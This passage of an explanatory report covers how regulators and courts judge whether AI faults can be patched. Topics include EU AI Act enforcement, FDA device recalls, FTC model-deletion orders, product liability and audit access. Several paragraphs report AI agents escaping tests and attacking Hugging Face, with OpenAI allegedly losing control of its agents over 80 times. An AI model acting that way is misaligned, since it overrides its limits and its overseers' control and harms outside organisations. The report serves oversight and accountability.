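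Enforcement has only begun. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, says the Commission sent its first requests for information about three weeks after its powers began. MLex reported that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Commission is also looking into incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents reached external organisations during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, considers the Act sufficient for autonomous agents. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has criticised the Act's enforcement.

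The Omnibus gave the AI Office a separate set of powers over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can order a company to explain its system and preserve data, and can inspect the company's premises in the EU. A company under investigation may offer *commitments*, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. It must reject commitments that can't ensure effective compliance. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, if the facts change materially, or if the decision rested on incomplete or misleading information. Periodic penalties can reach 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

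This would be a sensible way to accept a patch, because the acceptance is provisional. Much depends on what the company promises, because it can keep a promise to install an update while the fault continues, but not a promise to stay below a maximum failure rate, measured over a year of ordinary use.

### Recalls and planned updates of medical devices

In the United States, a company that corrects or withdraws a medical device to reduce a health risk generally has to report the action to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 10 working days. The company investigates the cause and has to check that its correction works. The FDA then records its own judgment of the cause in its public recall database, and may revise that judgment until the recall ends.

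The recorded causes are too broad to distinguish a patchable fault from a built-in one. "Software design", for example, could describe either a badly chosen cut-off, which an engineer can change in an afternoon, or a model that learned the wrong target.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common problem was a diagnostic or measurement error, which describes how the device failed but not why. A recall of an AI-enabled device may also concern a part that has nothing to do with AI. Still, the early timing suggests that many faults were already present when the devices went on sale.

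An update that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA review. In December 2022 Congress allowed developers to get some changes approved in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan for AI software should cover the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without another submission.

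Under such a plan, the supplier of the hypothetical triage model could retrain the model on new records every three months. The plan might allow a release only if the supplier is 95% confident that the model misses no more than 12% of seriously ill patients in any group. If the retrained model misses 10% of the seriously ill patients tested from group B, the supplier needs a sample of about 600 of them to reach this confidence. With 300, the supplier could be 95% confident only that the miss rate is no higher than nearly 13%, and would have to keep the old version or collect more cases.

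Fixing the pass mark in advance stops a developer from lowering it after seeing a disappointing result. But a plan covers only repairs that somebody foresaw. If the developer discovers that the model learned to predict cost instead of illness, a plan for adding records won't cover changing what the model predicts, and the developer would probably need a new review.

### Models built on unlawfully obtained data

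Some faults lie in how a company obtained its data, and improving the model's behaviour doesn't fix them. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that the company had misled customers about face recognition and had kept photographs after promising to delete them. Its 2021 order required Everalbum to delete the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with customers' photographs, however accurate they were.

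The FTC obtained a similar order in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. The FTC did not have to show in either case that the model made mistakes. Fine-tuning would not have helped, because the resulting model would still have come from the same data. Filtering the data and training again from scratch could fix such a fault, but that means building a new model.

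The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also concerned behaviour. The agency alleged that the company's face recognition had wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters, more often in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images and the models built from them, and barred it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. If it later returns to such technology, it must stop using any system whose risks it can't control, a condition close to a legal test for a built-in failure.

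European data protection law leaves more room for a technical defence. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board adopted Opinion 28/2024, which advises national authorities on models trained on personal data without a lawful basis. An authority can fine the developer, restrict the use of the data or order the deletion of the data that was processed unlawfully. If that data can't be deleted separately, the authority can order the deletion of the whole dataset or of the model, if that is proportionate.

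The Board makes an exception for anonymous models. If the developer can demonstrate that using the model involves no personal data, the unlawful training need not make its later use unlawful. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or through questions, must be insignificant given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The FTC's order against Everalbum applied whether or not anyone could recover a photograph from the models.

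A patch could in principle help a developer meet the Board's test, but a filter that stops a chatbot from giving out home addresses would not be enough if the addresses are still in the weights. Fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that post-training only suppressed, so an authority has good reason to ask for extraction tests on the model without its filters, both before and after further training.

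### Whether a safer design was available

An injured person can sue for a *design defect*, which exists when the whole product line is unsafe as designed. In many US states, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. California courts can apply a test that is easier on claimants. Once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court considers whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

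Some of the experiments described earlier provide the kind of evidence such a claim needs. After Obermeyer and colleagues retrained a health algorithm with a different target, its maker would have found it hard to argue that no better design was available. CaMeL is a less clear example because it made agents much safer but also less useful, so a court would have to decide whether that loss was reasonable. An impossibility proof would help the developer, though the claimant could still argue that nobody should have sold the product for that use.

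The company's patch may also become evidence that a safer version was possible. US federal courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair to prove a defect, because that might discourage companies from making repairs, but they can admit it to show that a repair was feasible if the company disputes that. California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's equivalent rule does not apply to claims of *strict liability*, which don't require proof of carelessness.

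The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A claimant must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove negligence. The directive also makes the proof easier in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the company doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
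- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for discrimination alone. Someone wrongly flagged by a welfare model would need to use another law. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. Jahangir's guests say members of the European Parliament have called for new rules, partly because of the incidents in which agents escaped from tests.

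### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which hundreds of the company's agents, running on experimental models, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It is not a product-defect claim, so California doesn't have to identify a safer design for the models. The complaint alleges that the incident resulted from OpenAI's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the company misled the public about its safeguards.

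OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If so, the models' behaviour may come from training methods all the labs share, which would make it harder to patch. But the reply doesn't address the complaint about the test environment, which OpenAI could have secured without changing any model. The company has also pointed to stronger safeguards and published reports since the attack.

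Much of the dispute is about evidence. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. The state says that in response to its subpoenas (legal orders to produce evidence), it received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that this prevents it from working out "appropriate fixes". A full list of the incidents would help. If most of the escapes used the same gap in the test environment, closing it might be enough, but if they used different routes, that would suggest that one more patch won't be enough.

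California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices. It also seeks repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). Boone adds that the state wants the company to give up profits from the practices. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

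Florida's 1 June 2026 suit over ChatGPT is closer to an ordinary product case. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists strict liability and negligence among the suit's claims, so the court may have to consider whether OpenAI could have designed the product more safely.

### What each kind of access allows an evaluator to test

A legal right to investigate is of limited use if the evaluator can only type questions into the product, as Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguished three kinds of access. *Black-box* access allows only queries, *white-box* access covers a model's weights and internal states, and *outside-the-box* access covers information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system. They concluded that white-box and outside-the-box access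 allow much closer scrutiny, and that auditors should disclose what access they had.

The table applies this idea to the question of whether a repair has worked:

| Access | What an evaluator can test | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the failure returns with new wording, new attacks or many attempts | The cause, and whether the model behaves differently in tests |
| Fine-tuning | Whether a few examples bring out a missing ability, and whether later training undoes the repair | Whether a better training method would give another result |
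| Weights | Whether the model holds information it doesn't use, and how deep its safety training goes | Which training data or decision produced the fault |
| Training data | Wrong labels, missing groups, planted documents and unlawful sources | Whether the data caused the failure, unless the evaluator can retrain the model |
| Incident logs | How often the failure occurred in use before and after the patch, and whether the later cases share a cause | Failures that nobody recorded |

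The rows aren't ordered from weak access to strong. Logs with software versions and encounter counts would reveal more about Waymo's update than its networks' weights would, while only training data can show that a label is wrong. Some tests need more than one kind of access. For example, an evaluator needs both the base model and the finished one to measure the depth of safety training word by word.

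Developers can also offer access but restrict it in ways that weaken the test. For example, an auditor who uses a company's fine-tuning service to test whether a repair lasts needs to know how much of the network the training changes, and OpenAI doesn't disclose this.

Regulators already have legal ways to get several of these kinds of access. NHTSA has asked Waymo for its incident records, and EU authorities will be able to demand training data for high-risk systems. The AI Office can already seek access to general-purpose models themselves. Private claimants usually have to persuade a court before they get such access.

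### Developers' objections

Security is a serious objection to sharing weights, because a thief could copy a model and train away its safeguards. Casper and colleagues answer that evaluators can test a model without taking a copy, either on the developer's premises or through an interface that runs their tests and returns only the results. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the interface could itself be attacked. Regulators should therefore have a specific test in mind before they ask for weights, especially since finding a fault inside a network has so far helped only modestly in repairing it.

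Companies also worry about their trade secrets. EU authorities have to keep what they receive confidential, and the AI Act allows access to source code only as a last resort. Confidentiality protects companies, but it also keeps information from the public. Parents in Austin, for example, can't see how many school bus incidents NHTSA has counted.

The expense depends heavily on the test. Probing a small model takes little computing, while testing one suspected dataset could mean retraining a leading model from scratch. A regulator could reasonably require the first kind of test routinely and the second only rarely. The European Union lets smaller companies supply simplified documentation and lets the AI Office recover its full costs from companies that break the rules.

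The hardest objection to answer is delay, because a useful patch protects nobody while it waits for approval. If Waymo had needed months of review before changing how its cars treat school buses, the cars would have kept passing the buses in the meantime. But the rules don't always require a wait. Under the EU's incident rule, a provider must inform the authorities before it makes changes that could hide the cause, but it doesn't need their permission. Under the FDA's change plans, the review happens before the fault appears. Where neither approach is possible, a company can restrict the product while it prepares the repair, as Waymo did on roads that might flood.

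A company can install a patch on the day a system fails and still preserve the evidence, which includes the old version, its logs and the inputs that caused the failure. If the new version works, an investigator needs the old one to tell whether the patch fixed the fault or the conditions that triggered it have stopped occurring.
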